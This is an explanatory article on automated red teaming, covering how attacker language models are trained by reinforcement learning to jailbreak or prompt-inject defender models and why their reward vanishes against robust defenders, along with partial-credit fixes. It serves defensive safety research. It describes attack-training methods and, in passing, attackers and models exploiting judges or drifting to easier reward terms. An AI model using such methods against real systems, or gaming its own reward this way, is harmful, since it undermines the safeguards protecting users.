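# Vanishing attacker reward when a defender language model becomes robust

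## How an attacker model learns, and why its reward can disappear

Automated red teaming uses one language model, the attacker, to find inputs that make another, the defender, misbehave. Developers do this because a model that meets an attack during training can learn to resist it, and because a machine can write far more attacks than a team of people. But the attacker learns from the attacks that work. Once the defender resists nearly everything, the attacker has hardly any successes to learn from, so its search stops making progress and any weakness it has not yet found stays unpatched.

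The *attacker* is a language model that writes inputs for the *defender*, the model under attack (many papers call it the target or the victim). The *judge* scores whether an attack succeeded, usually based on the defender's reply. It can be a classifier, a language model with a rubric, or a short program that checks for, say, a leaked identity number. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the idea of training the attacker by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards outputs that earned more.

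The two main kinds of attack are jailbreaks and prompt injections. A *jailbreak* gets a model to give harmful help it was trained to refuse. A *prompt injection* is an instruction planted in material the model reads, such as a web page or a tool's output, to divert it from its user's task. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained attackers of both kinds against OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and each kind needed a different judge. A general moderation classifier could do part of the judging for jailbreaks, because whether text is unsafe doesn't depend on the request. No general judge works for injections, because the same reply may be right for one user and a sign of hijacking for another, so a language model answered a separate yes-or-no question for each attack goal.

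The usual metric is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that succeed. Papers also report ASR@10, the share of test cases in which at least one of ten attempts succeeds.

A developer can train the attacker against a fixed defender, whose weights never change, or train both models together or in alternation, which is called *co-training* (or self-play, when both learn by competing with each other). Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft did both in *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026). Training against a fixed defender, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, raised their larger attacker's success rate on held-out harmful requests from about 23% to 79%, with a single message per attack. If an attacker can start learning against a fixed defender, it normally succeeds more often as training continues and so earns more reward. In co-training the defender learns too, so the attacker's success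 rate can fall even when the attacker's training is working properly.

### From scores to updates

Many recent attackers learn through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a model on mathematics. GRPO is a variant of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method that needs a second network, the critic, to estimate the expected reward. The critic is typically as large as the model being trained. GRPO drops the critic and uses the average score of a group of outputs as the estimate, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains.

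For an attacker, one round of GRPO runs as follows:

1. The attacker writes K different attacks for a single task, such as one harmful request or one instruction to inject.
2. The defender replies to each, and the judge gives each attack a reward r. In the simplest scheme r is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.
3. The training program subtracts the group's mean reward from each r.
4. It divides each result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread around their mean. The outcome is the attack's *advantage*.
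5. It then changes the attacker's weights so that attacks with a positive advantage become more probable and attacks with a negative advantage less probable. The larger the advantage, the stronger the push.

In symbols, the advantage of attack i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where the mean and the standard deviation run over the K rewards in the group. Two brakes limit how far the weights move. The first, clipping, compares an attack's probability under the new weights with its probability under the old ones, and removes the incentive for further change once that ratio leaves a narrow band around 1. The second is a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's word probabilities have drifted from those of a frozen reference model. The reference is commonly the model as it stood before training.

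If one attack in a group of eight succeeds, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The success gets an advantage of about +2.65, and each failure gets about −0.38. If four of the eight had succeeded, each success would get +1 and each failure −1. A lone success is therefore reinforced much more strongly than one of many, largely because of the division in step 4. Without that division, the lone success would get an advantage of only 0.875.

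Researchers disagree about whether to keep dividing by the standard deviation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that the division gives more weight to tasks whose outcomes barely vary, and that one proposal removes it for this reason. Removing it puts less weight on tasks where almost every attempt failed and a few succeeded. Against a robust defender, nearly every task with any success is like this, so someone training an attacker has more reason than most to keep the division.

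But the division doesn't help when all the scores in a group are the same. If all eight attacks fail, the mean is 0, every difference from the mean is 0, and so is the standard deviation. Zero divided by zero is undefined, so programmers add a tiny constant to the denominator or, as Bullwinkel and colleagues did, set the advantage to zero. Either way, the training signal doesn't make any attack in the group more or less likely. The same happens if all eight succeed, so GRPO needs at least two different scores in a group to learn from it.

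### How often a group carries information

*OR Else* (2026) makes the general point that the informativeness of a group-relative estimate depends on the size of the group and on how much the rewards in it vary. With success-or-failure rewards one can put an exact number on this. Call a group *informative* if it contains at least one success and at least one failure, and let s be the chance that a single attack on the task succeeds. If the K attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − s)^K, because each fails with chance 1 − s. The chance that all of them succeed is s^K. Everything else is an informative group, so its probability is

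1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K

Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, use this expression, averaged over tasks, to explain why attackers fail to learn against robust models. With K = 8 it gives about 57% when one attack in ten succeeds. At a success rate of 1% it gives 7.7%, and at 0.1% it gives 0.8%, or one group in 125. Larger groups help, as the formula shows for three group sizes:

| Chance that one attack succeeds | K = 8 | K = 32 | K = 128 |
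|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 57% | 96.6% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 27.5% | 72.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 3.2% | 12.0% |

When s is small, the formula is close to K times s, so each tenfold drop in the success rate cuts the share of informative groups about tenfold. Restoring that share takes about ten times as many attacks per task. Eight attempts give 57% at a 10% success rate, but a developer would need about 84 attempts per task to reach the same share at 1%, and about 843 at 0.1%. For every attempt, the attacker must generate an attack, the defender must reply and the judge must give a verdict. If the defender is a commercial model, the developer must also pay for its replies.

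In practice, each update draws on many groups at once, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose each update covers 32 tasks with eight attacks per task, or 256 attacks in all. About 8% of updates will contain no successful attacks if the success rate is 1%, and about 77% will contain none if it is 0.1%.

An average success rate can also overstate how much an attacker can learn. Suppose an attacker's ASR is 10% because it always wins on one task in ten and never wins on the others. If its successes were spread evenly across tasks, 57% of its groups would be informative. Here none are, whatever the size of K, so the attacker keeps collecting reward but learns nothing from it. A defender that has closed most of its gaps completely and left one wide open produces something like this pattern.

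### Few successes and none

A low success rate slows learning, but a larger training budget can compensate. Before training, the jailbreak attacker of Beutel and colleagues succeeded only about 1% of the time, but plain reinforcement learning on the moderation classifier's score raised that to 96%. The score was graded, so even failed attacks could receive different scores. A strict success-or-failure judge would probably have slowed learning.

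An attacker that never succeeds at the start of training has no reward to learn from. Yin and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to perform prompt injection directly against two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra. They tried two training methods, RL-Hammer and PISmith, both of which include ways to cope with scarce reward. PISmith comes from an overlapping team, so it is unlikely to have been chosen as a weak baseline. With either method, the trained attacker failed all ten attempts on each of the 560 test cases, against both defenders. PISmith, for instance, multiplies the advantage of a success by a factor that grows as successes become rarer. This helps when successes are rare, but when there are none, the advantage is zero and multiplying it has no effect.

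This is the *cold start* problem, in which the attacker has no successes when training begins. To avoid it, Yin and colleagues propose training against a sequence of increasingly robust defenders, so that the attacker has some successes at the start of every stage.

However, whether an attacker appears to have few successes or none depends partly on how many attempts are made. Yin and colleagues took an attacker that they had trained on a weaker model and ran it 1,800 times against GPT-5.6-Terra, with ten attempts on each of 180 tasks. It never succeeded, but they note that this does not prove the success probability is exactly zero. If the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, a true success rate as high as about 0.17% would still produce no successes in 1,800 attempts one time in twenty. At that rate, roughly one group of eight in 75 would be informative. So an attacker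 with no observed successes may still succeed too rarely for the attempts made so far to detect, and a training run of ordinary length could easily end before the attacker learned much from those rare successes.

An attacker can also get zero reward for reasons unrelated to the defender's robustness. An attacker that is itself a safety-trained model may decline to write attacks, which is why Beutel and colleagues began from a model without safety training. Bullwinkel and colleagues used a reasoning model (one that writes out its thinking before it answers), and it often recognised the task as adversarial and censored itself. After training with extra rewards for the quality of its reasoning and prompts, its success rate rose from 0% to 79% on one set of requests and from 0.5% to 71% on another. A judge that misses successful attacks would also produce zero rewards. A developer should therefore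 read the attacker's outputs before concluding that the defender is too strong to learn from.

### What moves the attacker when every attack fails

The attacker's weights can still change when its success reward is constant, because training objectives for attackers usually contain other terms. Those terms alone then determine the update.

If every advantage is zero, the KL penalty is the only part of the standard GRPO objective left, and it pulls the attacker back towards the reference model. At a cold start this has no effect, because the two models are still identical and the penalty is already at its minimum. Late in co-training, the attacker has moved a long way from its starting point, and the penalty begins to undo what the attacker has learned. How fast this happens depends on the weight of the penalty and the size of the update steps.

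PISmith has no KL penalty, but it has a bonus for entropy, meaning variety in the attacker's choice of words. The bonus grows as reward falls and switches off above a cap. It is meant to keep the attacker trying new things until something works. As Yin and colleagues point out, the bonus can still change the attacker when every attack fails, but the attacker then has no successful attack to build on.

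Rewarding form causes a subtler problem. Perez and colleagues wanted their attacker to ask questions, so they gave any output without a question mark a reward of −3. Suppose a similar rule is added to success-or-failure rewards in GRPO, and all eight attacks in a group fail, two of them also breaking the rule. The rewards are then six zeros and two scores of −3, which gives each of the six well-formed failures an advantage of about +0.58, as though it were a good attack. The attacker learns to write well-formed questions, as intended, but eventually every attack in the group is a well-formed failure and this signal disappears too.

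Beutel and colleagues rewarded success, similarity to an example attack, difference of style from earlier attacks, and brevity. They found that multiplying these scores worked best, because the attacker could not neglect any one of them. Under a product, an attack with a success score of exactly zero earns nothing, whatever its other scores. But their judge returned a probability, which is seldom exactly zero. Suppose eight failed attacks all score 0.01 on success and differ only in how closely they resemble the example. Their products are tiny but different, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation would scale those differences up to advantages of normal size. The update would then train the attacker at full strength to resemble the example. Beutel and colleagues also warn that a reward close to zero harms training, and they kept their brevity score between 0.5 and 1 so that it would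 not shrink the product too much.

In their jailbreak experiments, Beutel and colleagues scored success as the plain average of a moderation classifier's verdict and a check on whether the reply fulfilled the attack's specific goal. They observed that the attacker often ended up optimising for the classifier and largely ignored the specific check, which was harder to satisfy. The attackers reached success rates of 79% to 89% by the classifier's verdict, but at most 15% by the specific check. The versions that rewarded a series of varied attacks reached 3% on that check.

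In *AUTO-RT*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) attribute the same drift to the defender's robustness. They argue that as the defender gets safer, the judge marks nearly everything as safe, so the success reward no longer guides the attacker, which explores ways to satisfy the other constraints in the objective instead. In their experiments, those constraints were that strategies be varied and that attacks stay true to the original harmful request. Their results fit the argument but do not prove it. Against Llama 2 7B Chat, an attacker they trained with PPO succeeded 0.50% of the time, compared with 0.45% for asking the harmful question directly and 6.84% for an untrained attacker with four examples to copy. The trained attacker's strategies were more varied than the untrained one's, with an average similarity of 0.54 compared with 0.74, so it had apparently learned to satisfy the variety constraint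 but almost nothing about attacking.

The comparison across defenders supports the same conclusion. Against Vicuna 7B, a weaker model, training with PPO raised success by about seven percentage points over direct requests, and the trained attacker was only slightly more varied than the untrained one (0.64 against 0.70). Against Vicuna 13B, training raised success by about one point, and the difference in variety was large (0.51 against 0.77). A handful of defenders is weak evidence, and Liu and colleagues did not test whether the attacker does any better without the constraints, which would settle the matter.

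An extra reward term can also help the attacker reach its first success if it rewards something that real attacks have in common.

### Learned value estimates and pairwise preferences

The problem is easy to see in GRPO's arithmetic, but it also affects other methods, such as PPO. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes PPO's advantage as the Q-value, the reward expected after a particular choice, minus the V-value, the reward expected from the situation in general. The critic learns to estimate the V-value from experience.

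When a defender improves and attacks that used to work half the time stop working, the critic still predicts 0.5 at first. Each failure scores 0, so its advantage is about −0.5, and the update steers the attacker away from its old attacks without indicating which new ones might work. After enough failures, the critic's prediction and the advantages both fall to zero, leaving the attacker with no learning signal, as it would be under GRPO. A critic thus prolongs the stall by adding a period in which the attacker unlearns old methods without learning new ones. However, PPO's advantages don't depend on the other attempts in a group, so if an attack then succeeds, its advantage is close to +1 because the critic predicts almost 0. The attacker still has to find that success, and the 0.50% that Liu and colleagues measured came from a PPO attacker.

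Other methods train on pairs of outputs. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), for example, makes the output marked as better more probable relative to the other. If attacks are judged only by success or failure, two failed attacks tie, so neither can be marked as better. Two attempts on the same task differ with probability 2s(1 − s), the informative-group formula with K = 2, which is about 2% at a success rate of 1%. A developer can draw more attempts and pair a success with a failure, but this requires a group containing both, as GRPO does.

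One way to give the attacker a training signal when all its attacks fail is to have a judge compare pairs of failed attacks. The judge can always pick the one that came closer to succeeding, which provides information that a success-or-failure verdict leaves out. This signal is only as good as the judge's ability to tell which attack came closer, and if the judge does this poorly, the attacker learns from noise.

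AdvGame, an earlier co-training method, used DPO-style updates for both models. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, whose own GRPO runs were stable, AdvGame's developers chose these updates because they had found GRPO unstable. AdvGame's defender was more robust on two of four safety benchmarks and about level on the other two. On WildJailbreak, one of the two where it did better, attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against it and 21.2% against the best GRPO-trained defender. The two projects differ in many ways besides the form of the reward, so we can't conclude from the gap that training on preferences keeps an attacker learning for longer.

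### Why the defender pulls ahead in co-training

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the defender dominated when both models started from scratch. They attribute this to the defender having an easier task. The defender can already produce the refusals that stop clumsy attacks, while the attacker has yet to learn how to write attacks that work.

In this set-up, an attack that scores A for the attacker scores 1 − A for the defender. If every attack fails, the attacker's rewards are all 0 and the defender's are all 1. Because each model's rewards are constant, all advantages are zero, and both models stop learning from attacks at the same time. The defender therefore wins every round without becoming better prepared for a stronger attacker.

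The defender can still learn after the attacks stop working, because its training batches also include harmless requests. It earns reward for answering these helpfully, so that it cannot succeed by refusing everything, and this reward continues to vary. In principle, that could train the defender to comply more readily, with no successful attacks to counteract the change.

To keep the attacker competitive, Bullwinkel and colleagues first trained it alone, then trained the attacker and defender in alternating turns of ten steps. The attacker earned high rewards early in co-training, but its reward fell as the defender improved. Both models' performance then fluctuated before settling after about 500 steps.

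They also trained without the head start, using three random seeds for each version and 300 training steps. The final defender was weaker on all four safety benchmarks, with average ASR rising from 4.9% to 7.1% on HarmBench and from 21.8% to 32.1% on WildJailbreak. Because the standard deviation on WildJailbreak was 16.9 points, three seeds are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. The test also measures the defender's final robustness, so it provides less evidence about whether vanishing reward was the cause. A second comparison was consistent with this result. A defender trained against a 14-billion-parameter attacker let through 21.2% of the WildJailbreak attacks, compared with 31.7% for one trained against a 7-billion-parameter attacker.

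### The precedent in generative adversarial networks

Machine learning researchers encountered this problem in 2014 with generative adversarial networks (GANs), about eight years before Perez and colleagues trained one language model to attack another. A GAN consists of two competing networks. The *generator* turns random noise into samples, such as images. The *discriminator* receives both real and generated samples and outputs D, its estimate of the probability that a given sample is real. The generator learns to fool the discriminator. Bullwinkel and colleagues compare their own setup to a GAN, since their attacker and defender share one score with opposite signs, much as a GAN's two networks do.

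In the original design, the generator minimises log(1 − D) on its own samples. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) already identified a practical flaw in this. Early in training, the generator's samples are poor and the discriminator rejects them with high confidence, so D is close to 0. The curve of log(1 − D) is nearly flat there, so the generator gets almost no gradient, the quantity that sets the direction and size of each change to its weights.

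A discriminator normally computes an unbounded score, then converts it into a probability D, between 0 and 1, that a sample is real. The slope of log(1 − D) with respect to that score has size D. If the discriminator gives a fake a 0.001 probability of being real, the slope is 0.001, and it keeps shrinking as the discriminator grows more confident that the sample is fake. The generator therefore learns less when its fakes are easier to detect.

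The first remedy, from Goodfellow and colleagues, was to have the generator maximise log D instead of minimising log(1 − D). Both goals reward fooling the discriminator, and in their analysis both lead to the same end point, but the slope of log D has size 1 − D. For the same rejected fake, that slope is 0.999, about a thousand times that of the original loss. According to the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), the change has no deeper theoretical basis and is meant only to give each player a strong gradient when it is losing.

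The new loss became standard, according to *Stabilizing Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019). However, *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) proved that it leads to unstable updates, and that under the original loss the generator's gradient vanishes as the discriminator approaches perfection. The other obvious option was to limit the discriminator's training, but users then had to work out how much training to give it, which the 2017 paper identifies as a reason GANs were so hard to train. Choosing the number of steps per turn in attacker-defender co-training poses a similar problem.

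The GAN precedent carries over only partly to language models, because the desired outcome is different. In theory, GAN training ends with the discriminator unable to do better than D = 1/2, which is a win for the generator, the counterpart of the attacker. The developer of a safe language model wants the defender to win, so some loss of attacker reward is intended.

The other difference is that the remedy for GANs, changing the loss, may not work for an attacker model. As the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* points out, a GAN's generator receives the discriminator's gradients as well as its output, so it can learn which small change to a rejected sample would have made it more convincing. An attacker model writes discrete words, often to a defender it can reach only through messages, and gets back only a score. Changing the loss worked for GANs because D is a graded number, and the logarithm magnifies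 the difference between a rejected fake at 0.001 and one at 0.002. If the judge reports only success or failure, all failures score exactly zero, and reshaping the reward can't separate them.

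## Giving failed attacks partial credit

Some failed attacks come closer to success than others. One might draw a one-line refusal, while another gets the defender to discuss the subject in general terms or give half of what was asked before stopping. A judge that grades replies can distinguish between these attacks. *Partial credit* is a graded reward for a failed attack, based on the defender's reply or on the attack itself.

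The case for partial credit is strong because graded scores let GRPO learn from a group that contains no success. Suppose one attack in a thousand succeeds and one in fifty draws a reply somewhere between refusal and success. With groups of eight, an attacker scored only on success or failure can learn from 0.8% of groups. Giving partial credit for the in-between replies raises that to about 16%. Even if the true success rate were zero, the share would be about 15%, so partial credit could let an attacker start learning where no number of extra attempts scored as success or failure would.

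A developer can give failed attacks partial credit without loosening the definition of success. In *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026) at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia describe training an attacker against guarded financial-services applications. For many targets, a language model scored each reply's compliance with policy from 0 to 1, and the attacker received a reward of 1 minus that score. Only a compliance score below 0.25 counted as a break, but every score was used to train the attacker. *Red-TTT* (2026), which trains the attacker during the attack, likewise uses a classifier's continuous probability of success, so attacks below the success threshold still receive different rewards.

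### How AdvGRPO scores a failure

Bullwinkel and colleagues built partial credit into their method, AdvGRPO. Their judge, GPT-4.1, gives the defender's reply three whole-number marks from 0 to 10: *a* for how well it matches the attacker's goal, *c* for how harmful its content is, and *d* for how detailed it is. The attack reward is

A = a(c + d) / 200

A flat refusal has an *a* near 0, so it earns almost nothing, however long it is. A reply marked 6 for match, 2 for harm and 3 for detail earns 0.15, and only full marks on all three earn 1. In multi-message attacks, each message earns its own A, so an attack that fails in the end still gets credit for a message that drew a partly useful reply.

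Because A depends only on the defender's reply, it gives the attacker no direct feedback on its own writing. A separate prompt score does that:

P = f(g + h) / 200

Here *f* measures how faithful the attack is to its objective, *g* how well it follows the strategy in the attacker's instructions, and *h* how coherent and fluent it is. An attack that drifts to an easier topic has an *f* near 0 and loses nearly the whole score. Attackers that reason before answering also earn T = m(n + φ) / 200 for their reasoning, where *m* is commitment to the task, *n* is conciseness and φ is faithfulness to the objective. If the model decides during its reasoning not to attack, both *m* and T fall to about 0. For harmless requests in co-training, the defender earns H = a × d / 100, which omits the harm mark.

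The attacker's total gives A a weight of 1 and P and T a weight of 0.5 each. If the program added the weighted scores and then computed advantages, whichever score varied most would dominate. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore use Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, which *GDPO* (2026) introduced. For each score separately, the program subtracts the group mean and divides by the standard deviation. It then takes the weighted sum and rescales the results across the whole batch.

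The order matters, as four invented attacks show. The last two columns give their advantages under each method, before the final rescaling.

| Attack | A | P | Add, then normalise | Normalise, then add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | +0.96 | −0.08 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.3 | −1.35 | −1.08 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.9 | +0.96 | −0.08 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.58 | +1.23 |

Only the fourth attack got anything out of the defender. If the program adds the rewards before normalising, differences in how well the prompts are written outweigh that small success, and the update makes the fourth attack less likely. If it normalises each reward first, the fourth attack clearly scores highest. Normalising separately also preserves distinctions that GRPO loses. In a group with two attacks and two success-or-failure rewards, GRPO gives the attacks advantages of +1 and −1 whether the better one wins on one reward or both,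 because it normalises the sum. Normalising separately gives ±1 if the better attack wins on one reward and ±2 if it wins on both. *GDPO* reports that models trained with separate normalisation to call tools learned both the correct format and the correct answer better than under GRPO, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their defenders were less robust on average without it.

### Three levels instead of two

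Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution*, use a much coarser scale than AdvGRPO's judge. An off-the-shelf safety classifier labels each reply safe, controversial or unsafe, and the attacker earns 0, ½ or 1 respectively. With only three labels, the classifier has fewer chances to score two similar refusals differently, but it also misses real differences between replies that share a label.

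GRPO can also erase the difference between half credit and full credit. If one reply in a group of eight is controversial and the other seven are safe, the attack that produced the controversial reply gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if that reply had been unsafe. Half credit gives a smaller advantage than full credit only when both appear in the same group. With one unsafe reply, one controversial and six safe, the advantages are about +2.33, +0.90 and −0.54.

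### Comparing attacks in pairs

A judge can also rank failures without scoring them. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGame, a co-training method in which the attacker writes two attacks on the same request and the judge picks the winner. If the request is harmful, the attack that drew the more compliant reply wins, while on a harmless request the attacker wins by provoking a refusal. The defender answers each attack twice and the judge compares only the better answers, so an attack can't win because of a single bad reply. An attack that changes the meaning of the request automatically loses to one that keeps it.

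Paulus and colleagues chose to have the judge compare replies in pairs because language models are better at picking the better of two answers than at giving accurate scores. To test this, they had the judge score each reply on its own and trained on whichever score was higher. The resulting defender was weaker, with the attack success rate rising from 4.7% to 14.1% on HarmBench and from 8.5% to 30.8% on WildJailbreak, two safety benchmarks. Rewards during training looked better with separate scoring even though the final models were worse, which suggests that the models learned to exploit the judge.

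This is good evidence for pairwise judging but weak evidence that it helps the attacker in particular, because the same judge also trained the defender. In another run, the attacker learned only to format its attacks correctly, yet the defender still let through just 5.1% on HarmBench and 16.6% on WildJailbreak. Separate scoring did more damage than an attacker that didn't improve at jailbreaking, so much of that damage probably came through the defender's own training.

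Prompt injection needs a different comparison, because a more compliant reply isn't necessarily closer to a successful attack. As Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) point out in *Learning to Inject*, an injection succeeds only if the defender takes a specific action with the right details, such as sending an email to the right address. In *GPT‑Red* (2026), OpenAI announced a large attacker trained on prompt-injection scenarios. OpenAI says only that the attacker is rewarded for "eliciting a valid failure", which each scenario defines, and does not mention credit for near misses.

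AutoInject, the method of Chen and colleagues, compares attacks directly and keeps the best one so far for each task. A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, reads that attack and a new one and reasons about which is more likely to work before choosing one. AutoInject adds to the reward the probability that this model assigns to the new attack. Since the comparison ignores the defender's reply, it can distinguish between two attacks that drew identical refusals.

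An ablation, which removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, shows where this helps. On banking tasks against GPT-4.1-nano, an easy defender, removing the comparison lowered ASR only from 97.69% to 95.14%. Against the harder GPT-5-nano, ASR fell from 36.57% to 25.00%. The other results for GPT-5-nano suggest that the comparison works by improving training:

| | Without comparison | With comparison |
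|---|---|---|
| Attacker's weights fixed | 17.36% | 19.44% |
| Attacker trained with GRPO | 25.00% | 36.57% |

The comparison raises the attacker's success rate by two percentage points when its weights stay fixed and by nearly twelve when it learns. This is the most direct evidence here that partial credit helps an attacker learn when successes are rare. But the attacker already succeeded on 17.36% of tasks without training or the comparison, so it didn't start with zero successes. AutoInject also restarts training for each task, with up to 260 attempts, so the result applies to finding an attack for one task. It doesn't test whether partial credit keeps a general-purpose attacker learning as its defender improves.

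### Small differences become full-sized updates

Partial credit has a drawback under GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the scores. If four failed attacks score 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, their mean is 0.125 and their standard deviation is about 0.109, so their advantages are about −1.15, −0.23, −0.23 and +1.61. If every score were ten times smaller, the standard deviation would be too, and the advantages would not change.

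So a score difference too small to be meaningful can produce a full-sized update. Suppose eight attacks all draw flat refusals. AdvGRPO's judge gives seven of them zero but marks the eighth reply 1 for match and 2 for detail, which makes A equal to 0.01. That attack's advantage within A is +2.65, the same as it would get for a complete success when the other seven failed. A graded judge can cause this error by being off by a mark or two, while a success-or-failure judge would have to score a refusal as a success.

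Normalising each score separately makes this worse. It rescued the fourth attack in the earlier table because of a single score of 0.1, and it would have done so even if that score had been a judging error.

Giving partial credit a low weight doesn't solve the problem. Chen and colleagues adjust the weight of their comparison during training so that it doesn't outweigh real successes. This works when a group contains a success. But if every attack fails and only the comparison varies, its weight cancels out when the group's rewards are normalized.

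Zhang and colleagues encountered flat rewards when training a small helper model to protect another model by writing a safety instruction to go before each input. They trained the helper partly on maths problems that the protected model nearly always solved, so the rewards tied. To break the ties, they gave a correct answer 0.8 plus up to 0.2 for brevity. When every answer in a group is correct, only length affects the reward, and standard GRPO would push for shorter answers at full strength even though the bonus is small.

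Liu, Kemik and colleagues reduce the effect by adding 0.1 to the standard deviation before dividing by it. The four scores of 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 then get advantages of about −0.60, −0.12, −0.12 and +0.84. The scores ten times smaller get −0.11, −0.02, −0.02 and +0.16. In the example of eight refusals, the advantage of the misjudged refusal drops from +2.65 to about +0.08, while a single real success still gets about +2.03. They also discard any group whose standard deviation is below 0.001.

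The drawback is that the added 0.1 also suppresses early progress, such as an attacker's first real improvement from 0 to 0.01, along with the noise. A developer has to decide how large a gap the judge can reliably detect, ideally by having it score the same replies several times. Partial credit also weakens the case for dividing at all, because with graded rewards the division amplifies any differences in the judge's scores, not just rare successes.

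Graded scores also make missing measurements more harmful. Suppose seven attacks in a group score 0.1 and the eighth gets a placeholder of 0 because the judge's output was garbled. The eighth then gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38 each. Under a success-or-failure judge, all eight would have scored 0, so the placeholder would have changed nothing. Liu, Kemik and colleagues first give unscored attacks the worst score, so that a fault can't count as a win, and then remove them before the update.

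### Whether the attacker settles for partial scores

An attacker that gets partial credit for failed attacks may learn to fail in whatever way earns the most reward. AdvGRPO's formula adds the harm and detail scores together, so a reply that is on topic, fully detailed and completely harmless can score 10 × (0 + 10) / 200, or 0.5.

Suppose one style of attack reliably draws such replies, while another is flatly refused nine times in ten and succeeds completely the tenth time. The first style earns 0.5 on average and the second earns 0.1, so an attacker maximising its average reward would abandon the only style that works. With success-or-failure rewards, it would favour that style instead. With partial credit, in a group of seven attacks of the first style and one of the second, the second-style attack gets an advantage of −2.65 if it fails and +2.65 if it succeeds, which averages about −2.1.

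Once the attacker has settled, all eight attacks score about 0.5 and the advantages vanish again. Training stalls as before, but the respectable average reward now hides it. Three-level scoring has the same weakness if the attacker learns to draw controversial replies every time. Attackers do tend to favor the easier part of a reward. Those that Beutel and colleagues trained mostly satisfied the general moderation classifier and neglected the specific goal.

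One reply to this objection is to multiply criteria, so that doing well on one can't make up for failing another. Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, reward their attacker with

R = S × I, where S = (1 − r)(s + c) / 2

The refusal mark *r* is 1 if the defender refuses and 0 otherwise. The marks *s* and *c*, from 0 to 1, measure how specific and how convincing the reply is. I, also from 0 to 1, measures how far the reply fulfils the intent of the original request. The program multiplies S by I. If it added them, the attacker could remove the harmful part of the request, get a friendly answer and still score well on S. Multiplication gives that answer a low score because I is low.

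The quality of I depends on the judge. On 100 pairs that people also rated, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the human ratings and an average error of 0.169 on the 0-to-1 scale. That is accurate enough to catch an attack that is no longer about its original subject. But the error is comparable with the gaps between the four graded failures above, so the judge could easily misrank attacks with similar scores.

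A gate, which gives no reward below a threshold, is stricter than a graded intent score. Zhang and colleagues found that their attacker could earn high rewards with replies that drifted from the original request, so they now give an attack zero unless its text is similar enough to that request. Other projects compare the reply with the request, which requires querying the defender first. Checking the attack doesn't require a query, but it is a less direct test, because a faithful attack can still get an irrelevant answer. A strict threshold could also reject attacks that disguise the request well.

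Gates sometimes reject valid attacks, which then earn no reward. In one of the bank's tasks, the attacker must hide a given piece of personal data from a detector, and an attack that leaves the data out would look like a perfect evasion. Liu, Kemik and colleagues compared several ways of checking that the data was present. On 800 test cases, the most accurate check missed the data in 3.0% of the cases where it was present, and the worst missed it in 19.0%.

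These measures deal with attacks that drift off their subject, but they do less about replies that stay on the subject and are harmless. AdvGRPO could give harmless replies no reward by multiplying all three marks, as a × c × d / 1000. But then many more failures would score exactly zero, which is the problem partial credit was meant to solve. Each criterion that a developer makes compulsory reduces the reward an attacker can get from failed attacks, but also reduces what it can learn from them.

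AdvGRPO's attackers did not settle for partial credit when they trained against a fixed GPT-4.1. Their success rate rose from about 23% to 79%, as measured by a separate classifier that counts only harmful replies as successes. But GPT-4.1 was easy enough to attack that full successes were common from the start, so pursuing them could earn more reward than settling for half marks. Co-training is a harder test, and the attack reward eventually levelled off there despite the graded scores. Bullwinkel and colleagues stop training at that point because neither model improves afterwards and the defender may start to overfit to the attacker's narrow range of strategies.

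A judge may also credit an attacker for a failure other than the one the attack was aiming for. Liu, Kemik and colleagues identified 274 cases in which their judge, Claude Opus 4.8, credited a break but gave reasons that seemed to concern a different misbehaviour. One of the researchers reviewed them all by hand and confirmed that none had achieved the attack's objective. The team had picked the cases because they looked suspicious, so they don't show how common the error is. A specialised judge, TypeSafe Jev, rejected 223 of the 274, or 81.4%. It also rejected about a third of all the breaks that Opus had credited in a larger sample, so it is stricter in general, but it was much more likely to reject the false ones.

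The bank's existing scoring already gives no credit when the judge attributes a break to an unrelated failure, but this rule evidently misses some cases. Partial credit probably makes the problem worse, because a reply that misbehaves slightly in some unrelated way can earn a partial score without counting as a win, so an audit of wins would miss it. The comparison of judges used recorded conversations, so whether a stricter judge would train a better attacker is still untested.

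### When every reply is the same refusal

Partial credit based on the defender's replies works only if those replies differ from attack to attack. A very robust defender may answer almost every attack with the same short refusal, and the partial-credit designs then behave quite differently from one another.

| Design | What can still separate the attacks |
|---|---|
| AdvGRPO (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | The prompt score, and the reasoning score if there is one |
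| Three levels (Zhang and colleagues) | Nothing |
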